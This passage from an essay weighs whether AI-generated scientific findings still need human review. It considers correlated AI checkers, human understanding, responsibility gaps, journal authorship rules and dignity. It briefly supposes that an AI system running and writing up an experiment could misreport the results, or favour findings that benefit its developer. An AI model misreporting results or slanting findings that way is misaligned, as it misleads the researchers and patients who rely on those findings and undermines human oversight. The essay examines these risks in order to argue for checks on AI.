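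There is evidence that using varied AI checkers helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that a checking model was more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled the model that produced it. In simulations for *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), four AI checkers with different blind spots cut the lasting error rate from 25% to 14%. Perfect audits of a random 40% of items cut it only to 22%, because most of the audits fell on items that the checker already judged well. Occasional human spot checks may therefore add less than a varied set of AI checkers, though the simulations illustrate the mechanism without measuring how large the effect is in practice. AI systems that differ enough are hard to find, because the most accurate ones tend to make similar mistakes even when different developers build them.

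Experiments and proof checkers also provide independent checks. The result of a blood test does not depend on an AI system's assumptions about how the kidney works, and a proof checker applies fixed rules to each step. But a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and an experiment is an outside check only if whoever judges the claim receives accurate results. An AI system that designs the experiment, runs it and writes the report could misreport them. These limits explain why people remain the main outside check in most fields, at least for now.

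People might still have two advantages. One is contact with the world outside the training data. A kidney specialist may doubt a finding because of something she has seen in her patients that nobody has written down. In United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, Marwala (2026) asks people to contribute such contextual knowledge and to consider whether their situation differs from the conditions in which the system was trained. But a reviewer who only reads the manuscript makes little use of this advantage, and an AI system connected to laboratory instruments also has some contact with the world. Better access to the evidence can help both human and AI reviewers. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, audits of AI-produced research were 55% accurate when the auditor saw only the paper and 82% accurate when the auditor could also examine the code and logs.

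The other advantage is that people have separate interests. An AI system might learn to favour findings that benefit its developer, and a second system with the same training might favour them too. Human reviewers are also biased, by their rivalries, careers and favourite theories, but their interests differ. This advantage would disappear if the developer paid the reviewers or if its software wrote their reviews. A person who mostly defers to an AI system's verdict is not an independent check either.

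### When people could stop checking

Human review would lose this justification in a given field once the additional errors it removed no longer outweighed the true findings it rejected. That could happen because AI evaluators had few blind spots left, because differently built systems covered those blind spots, or because people had come to share them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes this point. As the overlap between what the human and the AI know increases, the range of AI ability in which the two together do better than either alone narrows. Above that range, the AI does better without the human. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental reason for human checks would carry less weight if people could align AI with human aims and verify that they had done so.

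Establishing that this point had arrived would be harder. An AI evaluator cannot certify itself, and a certified evaluator cannot safely certify a similar successor, because the successor may share its blind spots. Testing an evaluator on planted errors is not enough either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues that an evaluator can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those that the generator it checks tends to make, so the test has to use the generator's real errors.

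People would have to find those errors by some outside method, and ordinary review is too weak. Suppose specialists examined 300 randomly chosen findings that the evaluator had accepted and found no errors. If they never missed an error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted findings were false. If they caught only 30% of errors, the same result would rule out only error rates above about 3.3%. The certifiers would therefore need to repeat experiments or follow patients over time. They would also need to be independent of the company that sells the evaluator. If the evaluator passed, people could stop reviewing each finding in that field, but someone would have to repeat the test whenever the generator or evaluator changed or researchers applied them to a new kind of problem.

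## Understanding as a reason for human review

If an AI evaluator passed every test of its reliability in kidney medicine, people could stop reviewing findings in that field without letting more errors into the record. Doctors would have a long and accurate list of drugs that work. But after a few decades, nobody might be able to explain why the drugs work, or continue the research if the AI systems became unavailable. Those who defend human review for the sake of understanding think the field would have lost something science exists to provide, even if every finding were true.

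Heidari and Mohseni develop this argument in the most detail. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding, in service of human ends and values. They accept that science also aims at prediction, intervention and the accumulation of knowledge, but they don't think success at those could make up for a loss of understanding.

### What a community has to be able to do

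Understanding requires more than knowledge, which people can get from testimony alone. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a claim and, when necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep using these skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

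A group can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Suppose kidney specialists learn from an AI system how a blood-pressure drug protects the kidney and can repeat the explanation accurately. If they can't say which results would count against it, they comprehend the explanation but cannot assess it. If they can assess it only by asking the system, they have not retained the capability. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to erode assessment and capability most easily, because people can often still comprehend an AI system's findings.

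Collective understanding doesn't require anyone to understand everything. A pharmacologist, a statistician and a kidney specialist may each grasp part of a finding and depend on the others for the rest. But Heidari and Mohseni adopt the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes an empty idea if no member has to grasp anything. Three specialists who each forward questions to the same AI system understand the finding no better as a group than they do separately.

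"Durable" means that each generation of researchers passes its understanding on to the next. Storing the papers is not enough, because writing can't fully convey some research skills. Human ends and values are needed because understanding alone doesn't determine what researchers should try to understand. For example, the facts about kidney disease and malaria don't settle which deserves more work.

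Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for caring about human understanding. The intrinsic reason is that understanding is valuable in itself, beyond the knowledge that comes with it. The instrumental reason is that a community needs understanding to anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. The third reason is collective self-determination, because people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, and so cannot properly decide together what to do about it. Only the intrinsic reason makes understanding worth having regardless of how people use it, and it needs the most philosophical defence.

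### Why understanding might be worth more than knowledge

A tourist who correctly guesses that the station is on the left will reach it just as well as one who knows. Philosophers have long struggled to say what knowledge adds to a true belief. Jonathan Kvanvig, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, concludes that philosophers have overrated knowledge and that understanding has a better claim to special value. Pritchard (2008), in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value*, likewise argues that understanding, unlike knowledge, is distinctively valuable, and that it is the proper goal of inquiry.

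Pritchard's reason concerns achievement, meaning a success that people owe mainly to their own ability. An archer achieves something by hitting the target through skill, but not if the wind blew the arrow onto it. Carter and Gordon report in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* that he thinks understanding why something is so always involves a strong achievement of this sort. Knowledge does not always involve one. The traveller who asks the clerk for her platform knows where to go, but most of the credit belongs to the clerk.

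Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* reports that Pritchard also thinks people can come to understand something by luck but cannot know it by luck. On this view, a student who happens to pick the one accurate textbook from a shelf of bad ones could come to understand the subject from it, but because she picked it by luck, she would not know that what it says is true.

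Other philosophers object that coming to understand something need not be an achievement. A good teacher can make a hard subject easy, and AI systems may become very good teachers. If the value lies in the achievement, a researcher who grasps a result only after an AI system has laid out every step has gained less than one who worked it out, but if it lies in understanding itself, both have gained the same. Heidari and Mohseni call understanding an achievement, but they also accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help, so their principle seems to require only that understanding itself is valuable.

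Neither view specifies how much understanding is worth. A patient could agree that understanding has unique value and still prefer researchers to spend the money on finding a second drug.

### An archive nobody can explain

A related dispute is about what counts as progress in science. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science makes progress precisely when scientific knowledge increases. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress* (2016), replies that it makes progress precisely when scientists come to grasp how to explain or predict more of the world correctly. For example, he counts Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid, as progress because it increased understanding, although in his view no new theory or phenomenon became known.

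Suppose someone has removed the 100 false findings from the batch of 1,000 and archived the 900 true ones. Whether the archive is progress depends on the account of progress and on what people have done with the findings.

| | Nobody has read them | Researchers accept them but cannot explain them | Researchers can explain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | No progress yet | Progress | More progress |
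| Dellsén | No progress yet | Progress if they support predictions in varied conditions | Progress |
| Heidari and Mohseni | Potential progress | Potential progress | Progress, once people can also criticise and build on them |

On Bird's account, the unread archive is not yet progress, because nobody knows what is in it. Science advances once researchers accept the findings on good evidence that the AI system is reliable, even without an explanation. An explanation would add to the progress, since Bird thinks understanding something means knowing the causes, processes or laws that brought it about.

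Dellsén's account allows some unexplained findings to count as progress. He argues that someone who can predict changes in the weather from a variety of barometer readings partly understands the weather, even if she cannot explain it. A single correct prediction would not be enough. An archive that let doctors predict how the kidney drug would work at different doses and in different patients would therefore bring some progress, but a list of isolated facts would not. In a later paper, *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén describes progress as enabling understanding. On that view, the archive might count as progress before anyone had learned from it, as long as people could learn from it.

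The choice of account would affect how a funder spends its money. Suppose it could pay for either 100 more unexplained findings or explanations of 10 existing ones. The 100 findings might be the better choice on Bird's account, but the explanations would be better on Dellsén's unless the new findings supported a wide range of predictions. The dispute is still open. Park defends Bird's account in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* (2017) and argues that Dellsén's criticisms fail. Dellsén answered him in *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge* (2018). Heidari and Mohseni side with Dellsén, but their position doesn't depend on his being right. They could concede that the archive is progress and still hold that a science which produced only archives would be missing one of its aims.

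Botvinick and Gershman argue that scientific understanding must be human, in a debate that Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) published as *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* They say that basic science aims to understand nature and that people cannot hand this over to a machine, whereas an engineer may be satisfied with a system that predicts well and explains nothing. Even if an AI system could represent aspects of nature that no human mind can, they would want researchers to extract as much insight from it as possible. In their reply, Schulz and colleagues reject the idea that people must keep control of which topics to study, but they do not claim that an AI system's understanding could replace a person's.

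### Losing understanding without noticing

In *After science* (2025), Evans and Duede describe how the archive might grow. Curiosity used to lead people to try to understand nature, and understanding it often let them control it. AI is beginning to let people control nature before they understand it, and in some cases seems to make understanding unnecessary. Evans and Duede warn that this could weaken the curiosity that leads scientists to new questions. If they are right, fewer people would want to explain what is in the archive. But this is a prediction, and the opposite could happen, because unexplained results have often made scientists curious.

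Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. A doctor who reads a fluent summary of how the kidney drug works may think she understands it until a colleague asks whether it would help patients with normal blood pressure. Messeri and Crockett add that such illusions can hide the growth of monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Their paper classifies scientists' hopes for AI and describes the risks, so it does not show how common the illusion is. But it does give a reason to test whether people understand a finding instead of asking them whether they do.

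In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such a test on programmers. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the rest worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts they had just used.

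The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and four who relied on it to debug or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote their own code averaged 65%. Engineers who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood averaged the highest, 86%, but there were only two of them. The engineers also chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

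Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who hand over the whole task learn less, but he disputes how much the result proves. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model even then, and about half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code. Excluding them, the AI group was 25% faster. Goedecke adds that engineers who learn less from each task may make up for it by completing more tasks. If the quiz scores measure learning, the AI group learned about three quarters as much per task, so they would need to complete a third more tasks to keep up. At the average speeds in the experiment, they would complete only about 9% more.

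A larger experiment found a similar effect on much simpler work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had started with the assistant did worse on these and were less persistent, as measured by how often they skipped a problem even though there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

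Both experiments show that people can complete a piece of work with AI and come away less able to do or check it themselves. Debugging is the part of Shen and Tamkin's quiz that most resembles reviewing. Each experiment lasted a single session, and neither tested experienced scientists, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. But if a field lets AI do its trainees' work, it could have few people able to review its research twenty years later.

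### Whether science has always lost understanding

Science has continued despite earlier losses of understanding. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. An opponent of human review can argue that science can also continue without people understanding the knowledge that AI produces.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that no community has ever understood everything, and that a practice should be judged by whether it moves a community closer to the abilities they describe or further away. They see two differences between AI and earlier tools. First, when researchers stopped doing calculations by hand, the understanding usually passed to other people whom anyone could question, such as the specialists who built the software. AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. Second,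 earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the checks through which people would otherwise notice its errors.

The first difference depends on what fields choose to fund. A field that delegates its statistical work to an AI system can still employ statisticians who understand the methods, and a few dozen might be enough. That is a good reason to keep some specialists, but not to require every researcher to keep the skill or a person to review every finding.

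Many AI findings also don't replace anything people already understand. If a field understands all 500 of its findings and AI adds 900 that nobody can explain, the share it understands falls to 36%, but people still understand the original 500. The field is worse off only if later research or medical practice comes to depend on the 900, because people would then be relying on findings they can't examine.

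The second difference does more to support human review. A researcher who misuses statistical software may still notice the mistake if a drug appears to add 80 years to patients' lives, because she has to interpret the result. If AI systems run, interpret and check the study, no person is in a position to notice. But this worry is about undetected errors, so it shrinks as AI evaluators improve. Heidari and Mohseni show that AI differs from a statistics package, but they don't show that every loss of understanding matters. Under the strong assumption, their reply relies more on the value of people being able to judge at all than on the errors people would catch.

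### From understanding to review

Even if a field needs people who understand its findings, those people may not need to decide which findings to accept. An AI evaluator could admit the kidney finding to the record, and another system could later teach it to the specialists. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) defend human understanding in a way that allows for this. They argue that understanding remains valuable when people aren't needed to correct errors, that it can develop during or after the AI system's work, and that engineers should design for it even if it would change neither the result nor the decision to use it.

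Learning from the system that made the discovery has its own risk. In *The sophist in the server*, Colangelo and Galli (2026) describe asking a language model about a biological puzzle they had been unable to solve for some time. It gave them a polished account of the mechanism, then argued the opposite case just as confidently when they asked for it. A specialist who heard only the first account might mistake its fluency for evidence.

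Kubsch argues that learners have to evaluate what an AI system tells them if they are to learn from it. People build connected knowledge by thinking hard about a claim, and he says they think harder when they are deciding whether to believe it than when they trust the source. If he is right, understanding requires judging. But the specialists could do this judging for themselves on Tuesday, after the AI evaluator had decided, without having any authority over the finding.

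Review doesn't guarantee understanding either. A reviewer who confirms that a drug trial was large and that a second team got the same result has good reasons to approve the finding, even if she doesn't know why the drug works.

The argument therefore needs a further premise, most obviously that understanding a claim includes being able to reject it. Heidari and Mohseni include critical assessment in their definition of understanding. Dellsén, however, holds that understanding requires neither belief nor justification, so on his account a scientist could understand something without having checked whether her explanation was well supported. Critics dispute this, but anyone who relies on Dellsén to argue that understanding is valuable has to justify review on other grounds.

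A single person probably doesn't need authority over an explanation to understand it. A student can understand why the moon has phases without having the power to remove the explanation from the textbook, though she does need to be able to see what would count against it.

The premise is more convincing for a community. Suppose the specialists discover a flaw in the kidney finding, but the AI evaluator keeps the finding in the record and doctors go on prescribing the drug. The specialists can criticise the finding among themselves, but the community cannot correct it. A community can contest its own claims only if its members' objections can change what it accepts. People therefore need the authority to overturn a finding at some point, but they don't need to approve each one before it enters the record.

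Heidari and Mohseni give another reason for involving people earlier. They see a reviewer as the community's test of whether other people can understand and contest a claim, so when she cannot follow a paper, the authors have more to explain. If an AI evaluator accepted papers on correctness alone, authors would have less reason to write for human readers. A journal could let AI check that a paper is correct and then ask a specialist to explain it back. She could still return the paper, so this would be human review, but she would be judging whether people can follow it rather than whether it is true.

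The need for practice is a weaker reason for human review. People who never judge findings may lose the ability, but researchers could practice on findings with planted errors, as pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, without having to judge all 1,000 real findings.

Reviewing everything could leave people understanding less. A team of specialists with 1,000 hours to review 1,000 findings can spend one hour on each, or 50 hours on each of the 20 that matter most. An hour might be enough to approve a finding but is rarely enough to understand it. A field that wanted its members to understand its most important results might therefore ask them to do less routine review, if it could trust AI evaluators to do it instead.

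## Responsibility as a reason for human review

The third argument for human review is that a person should examine a finding so that somebody can answer for it. If a field left routine review to AI evaluators, they would still accept some false findings. When one of these harmed patients, their families would want to know why doctors had relied on it. An AI system could produce an explanation, but nobody could hold the system accountable for it.

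The argument starts from the premise that anyone who offers a claim for others to rely on must be able to answer for it. Current AI systems cannot, so a person must answer for the claim instead. A person can honestly do that only after examining the claim, so AI-generated knowledge needs human review.

AI systems may be able to give reasons, but a scientist who gives a reason also commits herself to it. If a colleague shows that it fails, she has to find a better one or withdraw her claim, and other scientists will trust her less if she does neither. The language model that explained a biological puzzle to Colangelo and Galli, then argued the opposite case just as confidently, lost nothing by doing so. Its developer might lose customers, but the model has no licence or reputation that anyone could take away.

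The idea that people must examine the claims they take responsibility for is easier to dispute. A publisher takes responsibility for books its directors have never read, and an insurer pays for accidents it did not investigate in advance.

### One false finding, four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the AI system from the earlier example, which treats newborns' kidneys like adults', reports that a dose of a blood-pressure drug is safe for newborns. A human reviewer approves the finding, a hospital adopts the dose, and several babies become seriously ill. The question "Who was responsible?" could mean at least four things.

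They might mean causal responsibility, which covers everything that contributed to the harm. The AI system, the reviewer and the doctor who prescribed the drug all have some. So would a power cut that had delayed the babies' treatment, so something can be causally responsible without being at fault. Legal liability determines who has to pay or face punishment. A court might order the developer to compensate the families even if nobody there had been careless, as many countries' laws already allow for defective products.

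Someone is blameworthy if they did wrong and have no good excuse. The reviewer is to blame if she read only the abstract, but probably not if she did everything a competent specialist would have done. Even then she is answerable, because the families can ask why she thought the dose was safe. She might reply that the paper cited a study as evidence about newborns' kidneys, but the study turned out to be about older infants. That reply would also help other reviewers know what to check.

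In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people should want to be accountable in this sense, although nobody wants to be blameworthy. Giving one another reasons is part of how people reflect on what they do and take part in social life.

Responsibility is a reason for human review mainly because of answerability, the duty to explain one's decisions, rather than compensation or blame. A company can compensate people for harm without having looked at the finding, and sometimes nobody is to blame. The instrumental reason for answerability is that people who expect to explain their decisions may take more care. That reason would disappear if AI evaluators made fewer mistakes than careful people. The non-instrumental reason is that people who are harmed are owed an explanation, however rare such harm has become.

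But the need for someone to answer for harm is a poor reason to allow more of it. No family would choose a less accurate reviewer just because she could explain her extra mistakes. This need is therefore a reason to have a person work alongside an accurate AI evaluator, but little reason to replace the evaluator with a less accurate person.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what to expect, and so is responsible while the machine works as specified. The manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This arrangement fails for a machine that changes its own rules during use, because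 neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsies in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. A healthy patient who is wrongly told that she has cancer may suffer badly, yet the programmer made a sensible choice and the system's limits were public. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the system is meant for places that have no expert, and it would be unnecessary if an expert were always available.

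The footnote is a serious challenge to human review, since the shortage of reviewers is the reason for automating evaluation. But the challenge is weaker for research than for diagnosis. An expert who checks a biopsy does nearly all the work of diagnosing it, while checking a discovery can be much quicker than making it. If a finding would take a team a year to produce and a specialist a week to examine, the AI system would still be extremely useful even if a specialist examined every finding.

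Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias describes only one responsibility gap, in blame, and puts too much weight on machines' ability to learn. Companies and bureaucracies already produce harms for which no individual is clearly at fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. AI makes this problem worse because it involves more people and is hard to predict or explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add three other gaps. A doctor may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient because she relied on an opaque system. A public agency may rely on private experts whom citizens cannot question. Engineers or managers may think only about a system's technical benefits and never see preventing harm as their job.

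Human review helps most with the doctor's problem, because a reviewer who has examined the finding can explain why it seemed reliable. It may not help at all with the problem of many hands, because the reviewer is one more person who can blame someone else for the mistake.

Some philosophers, such as Daniel Tigard (2021), deny that there is a responsibility gap. One argument for this view is that people can be responsible for the decision to use the system. If a hospital knows that 1 in 100 of a system's recommended doses is wrong, it can't call the harm unforeseeable just because it didn't know which doses would be wrong. The hospital is to blame if it took the risk recklessly, but if it took a reasonable risk with proper safeguards, nobody is to blame, as with many accidents that involve no AI. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society then shares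 the cost.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people who dismiss the responsibility gap underestimate how much AI changes the conditions for blame, and overlook the other gaps. The case for human review doesn't depend on which side is right, because the manager who chose the system may be fully responsible for that choice and still not know why the newborn dose seemed safe.

### What journals ask people to answer for

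Scientific publishing already applies a version of the argument. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted it or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work by ensuring that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved. The corresponding author should also remain available after publication to respond to criticism. ICMJE says that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

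In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything produced with AI's help. Authors have to answer for errors, plagiarism and missing attributions in AI-generated text, and hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct, according to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* asks reviewers who use AI to disclose it and to ensure that its output is appropriate and valid.

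The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on ethical standards, also gave a legal reason in its 2023 position statement. AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. Human authors are fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts AI produced. The new code of conduct that COPE introduced in 2026 has no separate provision on AI. COPE's executive officer explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that specific rules could be out of date by publication, and that the general principles of transparency, integrity and accountability also cover AI.

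COPE treats answerability as more than a means to accuracy. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that journals should retract a paper if there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research". A journal could therefore retract a finding because nobody can answer for it, even though it might well be true. But COPE separates correcting the record from assigning blame. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that editors judge a paper's credibility while the authors' institution investigates culpability, and that an editor who is confident a paper is unreliable should not wait for the investigation. In the newborn case, the journal could withdraw the finding at once and leave the question of fault for later.

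The rules place most of the burden on authors. An author who examines an AI-written paper and is willing not to submit it has already done a human review. The argument from responsibility does not obviously require a second person to repeat that review, though the need for an independent check might.

Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, thinks editors cannot reliably find out who or what wrote a manuscript. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, he argues that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they prove false. The guarantor need not have written any of the paper. Schuklenk also reports that some authors now send the journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week. An author who submits three in a 40-hour week would have about 13 hours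 to check each one. The threat of sanctions might make such authors slow down, but if it doesn't, the journal can punish them only after others have relied on their mistakes.

Lloyd (2025), in *Epistemic Responsibility*, wants a person to check every factual claim in AI-generated content. A paper containing such content should name that person at the top, with contact details, as evidence that the checking took place. A research assistant could do the checking and would share responsibility with the author.

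*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) objects that many human authors would also fail the responsibility requirement that excludes AI. In large medical collaborations, there may be no one who understands the whole study well enough to vouch for it. If ICMJE means only that an author must be able to arrange for someone to investigate problems, a coordinator who did none of the research could qualify. Levy sees three options for journals: stop requiring responsibility, and perhaps admit AI authors; enforce the requirement and exclude many people; or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

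Segerdahl reports on The Ethics Blog that Helgesson and Bülow consider the last option the right reading of the existing rule. They add that an author who suspects a problem elsewhere in the study has a duty to raise it and see that someone investigates. Under this reading, human reviewers have a more precise job when AI has done part of the work. If a statistician, a pharmacologist and a kidney specialist write a paper together, someone answers for each part. If an AI system replaces the statistician, nobody answers for the statistics until a person examines them and accepts responsibility for them.

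### Holding developers and institutions responsible instead

Doctors use a blood-pressure monitor's readings without anyone reviewing each one. The manufacturer answers for the design and the hospital for maintenance. Critics of human review can propose the same for an AI evaluator, with the developer answering for its error rate and the journal for choosing it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can hold developers to account, though not yet the systems themselves.

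This arrangement could even lead to human review where it saves more than it costs. In the earlier example, adding an independent human reviewer cut the number of false findings accepted from 46 to about 32. If a developer had to pay $100,000 for each false finding accepted, the reviewer would save about $1.4 million across the batch of 1,000, or $1,400 per finding reviewed. If each error cost only $1,000, the saving would be about $14 per finding, and the developer would probably not use a reviewer.

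The arrangement doesn't provide a reason for accepting a particular claim. A monitor's general accuracy is a good reason to trust today's reading because it takes the same measurement again and again, but a research finding is a new claim with its own evidence. Telling the families that the evaluator is right 99% of the time would not explain why anyone thought this dose was safe for newborns. To explain that, the company would need someone who had looked into the dose's safety.

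That person could look into it afterwards, though. Investigators reconstruct a plane crash without having supervised the flight, and a specialist could reconstruct why an AI system accepted the dose if the system kept adequate records. A later investigation may be enough for early findings that only other researchers will use. It is much less satisfactory for a drug dose, because a doctor has to give the parents reasons before treating the baby.

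### Signatures without control

A journal could satisfy the demand for a responsible person by hiring someone to sign every finding. If she had to sign 1,000 in an eight-hour day, she would have about 29 seconds for each. If one of them gave a wrong dose for newborns, the AI's developer and the journal could both point to her signature.

Zhu and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without sufficient control can create what Elish (2019) called a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person with little control over an AI system can absorb the blame for its failures and protect the people who built it or profit from it. To have sufficient control, a reviewer needs time, expertise and an employer who will not punish her for refusing to sign, and having one of these does not make up for lacking another. Santoni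 de Sio and Mecacci note that people may want a scapegoat more when it is hard to find anyone who is really at fault.

This kind of review can be worse than none. Because of the signature, the families may spend years pursuing someone who could not have prevented the harm. Otherwise, they would have gone straight to the company, which had the money and the records.

Defenders of human review can reply that the scapegoat doesn't count as a reviewer, because she has no real authority to reject anything. The reply is fair, but it makes their proposal more expensive. If a specialist needs two hours for each finding, 1,000 findings would take about a year of full-time work. A field that can't pay for this would have to accept fewer findings, or publish some clearly labeled as not vouched for by any person. A reviewer should also be able to limit what she signs for, perhaps by stating that she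 has checked the statistics but not the assumptions about newborns' kidneys. The managers who set her workload should be held responsible for it.

### Whether AI systems could become answerable

The argument depends on what current AI systems lack, and they could gain some of it. Heidari and Mohseni point out that communities decide who has the standing to be held responsible, and have changed who has it before. A scientific community might keep a public record of each system's claims, require the system to defend them, and stop using any system that failed to withdraw a refuted claim or correct later work based on it.

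Losing its place might not matter to an AI system the way losing a career matters to a scientist. But if sanctions are meant to ensure that claims come with reasons and that mistakes get corrected, a system that reliably did both might not need to fear anything. If sanctions are also meant to let the families direct their anger at someone who can feel its force, the system would need to be a very different kind of thing.

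Listing a chatbot as an author would not by itself enable a journal to get a binding answer from it, and the chatbot's developer might use the listing to avoid giving one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a related worry that proposals for "electronic personhood" may underestimate the need for people to remain morally responsible.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that it would be hard to deny standing to AI systems that could take part in the practices through which scientists answer for their claims. They would still want human checks, but for the sake of independence rather than responsibility. Responsibility is therefore an unusual reason for human review, because greater accuracy alone would not remove it, but AI systems that could really answer for their claims might.

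### How much the responsible person has to understand

Zhu and colleagues argue that accountability requires a person to have as much understanding as their responsibility calls for, access to the evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. This explains why the person who signs 1,000 findings in a day cannot properly answer for them, because if someone asked her about the newborn dose, she could say only that the system had approved it.

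The word "appropriate" keeps the requirement modest. A specialist who answers for the safety of the dose needs to know how newborns' kidneys differ from adults'. A hospital manager who answers for adopting the dose needs to know who checked the evidence and which patients it covers, but not the pharmacology. Neither has to know how the AI computed its result.

Zhu and colleagues hold that accountability requires understanding, but they add that an organisation may remain responsible for what it did not understand if it had a duty to acquire the knowledge. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility by making sure that none of its staff understood what they approved. The requirement of understanding is best read as a condition for giving someone a responsibility fairly, and an employer that ignores it is still answerable.

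An institution could also meet the requirement by narrowing the reviewer's job. A journal might ask its reviewer to answer only for whether the AI evaluator ran without technical faults. She could understand that fully, have all the evidence she needed and be free to refuse, and still nobody would be able to explain why the dose seemed safe. So each person's understanding has to fit their job, and the jobs together have to cover the questions that people who rely on the finding are entitled to ask.

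For findings that could seriously harm people, the argument supports having a named person who has real power to reject a finding and understands it well enough to give reasons for her decision. She could be an author, a reviewer or a hospital specialist. She need not be a better judge than the AI evaluator, and she need not know why the finding is true as long as she can say what evidence supports it.

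A reviewer who can refuse an AI system's findings will reject some true ones if the system's judgment is better than hers. Heidari and Mohseni would require people who override an AI system's proposals to do so openly, so that others can contest the decision. A reviewer who blocked a useful treatment would then have to answer for that too.

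## Dignity as a reason for human review

A field could name a responsible person for every finding and still treat people badly. Its researchers might spend their careers passing on conclusions they had no part in reaching, and its authors might never hear from anyone who had thought about their work. People who object to this often say it offends human dignity.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites a survey that found five meanings of "dignity" in US Supreme Court opinions alone. He argues that the word is useful only once a fuller moral theory gives it content. Defenders of human review use it for at least three claims: that people should think for themselves, that authors are owed a hearing by someone they could persuade, and that seeking the truth is part of a good life. The claims concern the interests of different people and apply to different reviews.

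### Thinking for oneself

In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He thought people bring it on themselves when they lack courage rather than intelligence. His examples were people who rely on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor to choose their diet.

One argument for human review is that rational beings respect their own capacity to judge by using it. A person who accepts whatever an AI evaluator approves isn't using that capacity, so people should judge AI-generated knowledge for themselves. The argument concerns the dignity of anyone who has to decide what to believe, and it applies to every finding, including those no human wrote.

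But dignity is a poor argument for giving the decision to a human reviewer. Suppose a specialist approves 20 kidney findings, and 5,000 doctors accept them because she did. She has used her own judgment, but the doctors have relied on hers, just as they would have relied on the AI evaluator's. Kant's own examples of people who guide others, a pastor and a doctor, were human. If it is wrong to live under another's guidance, replacing the AI evaluator with the specialist avoids that wrong only for her, not for the 5,000 doctors.

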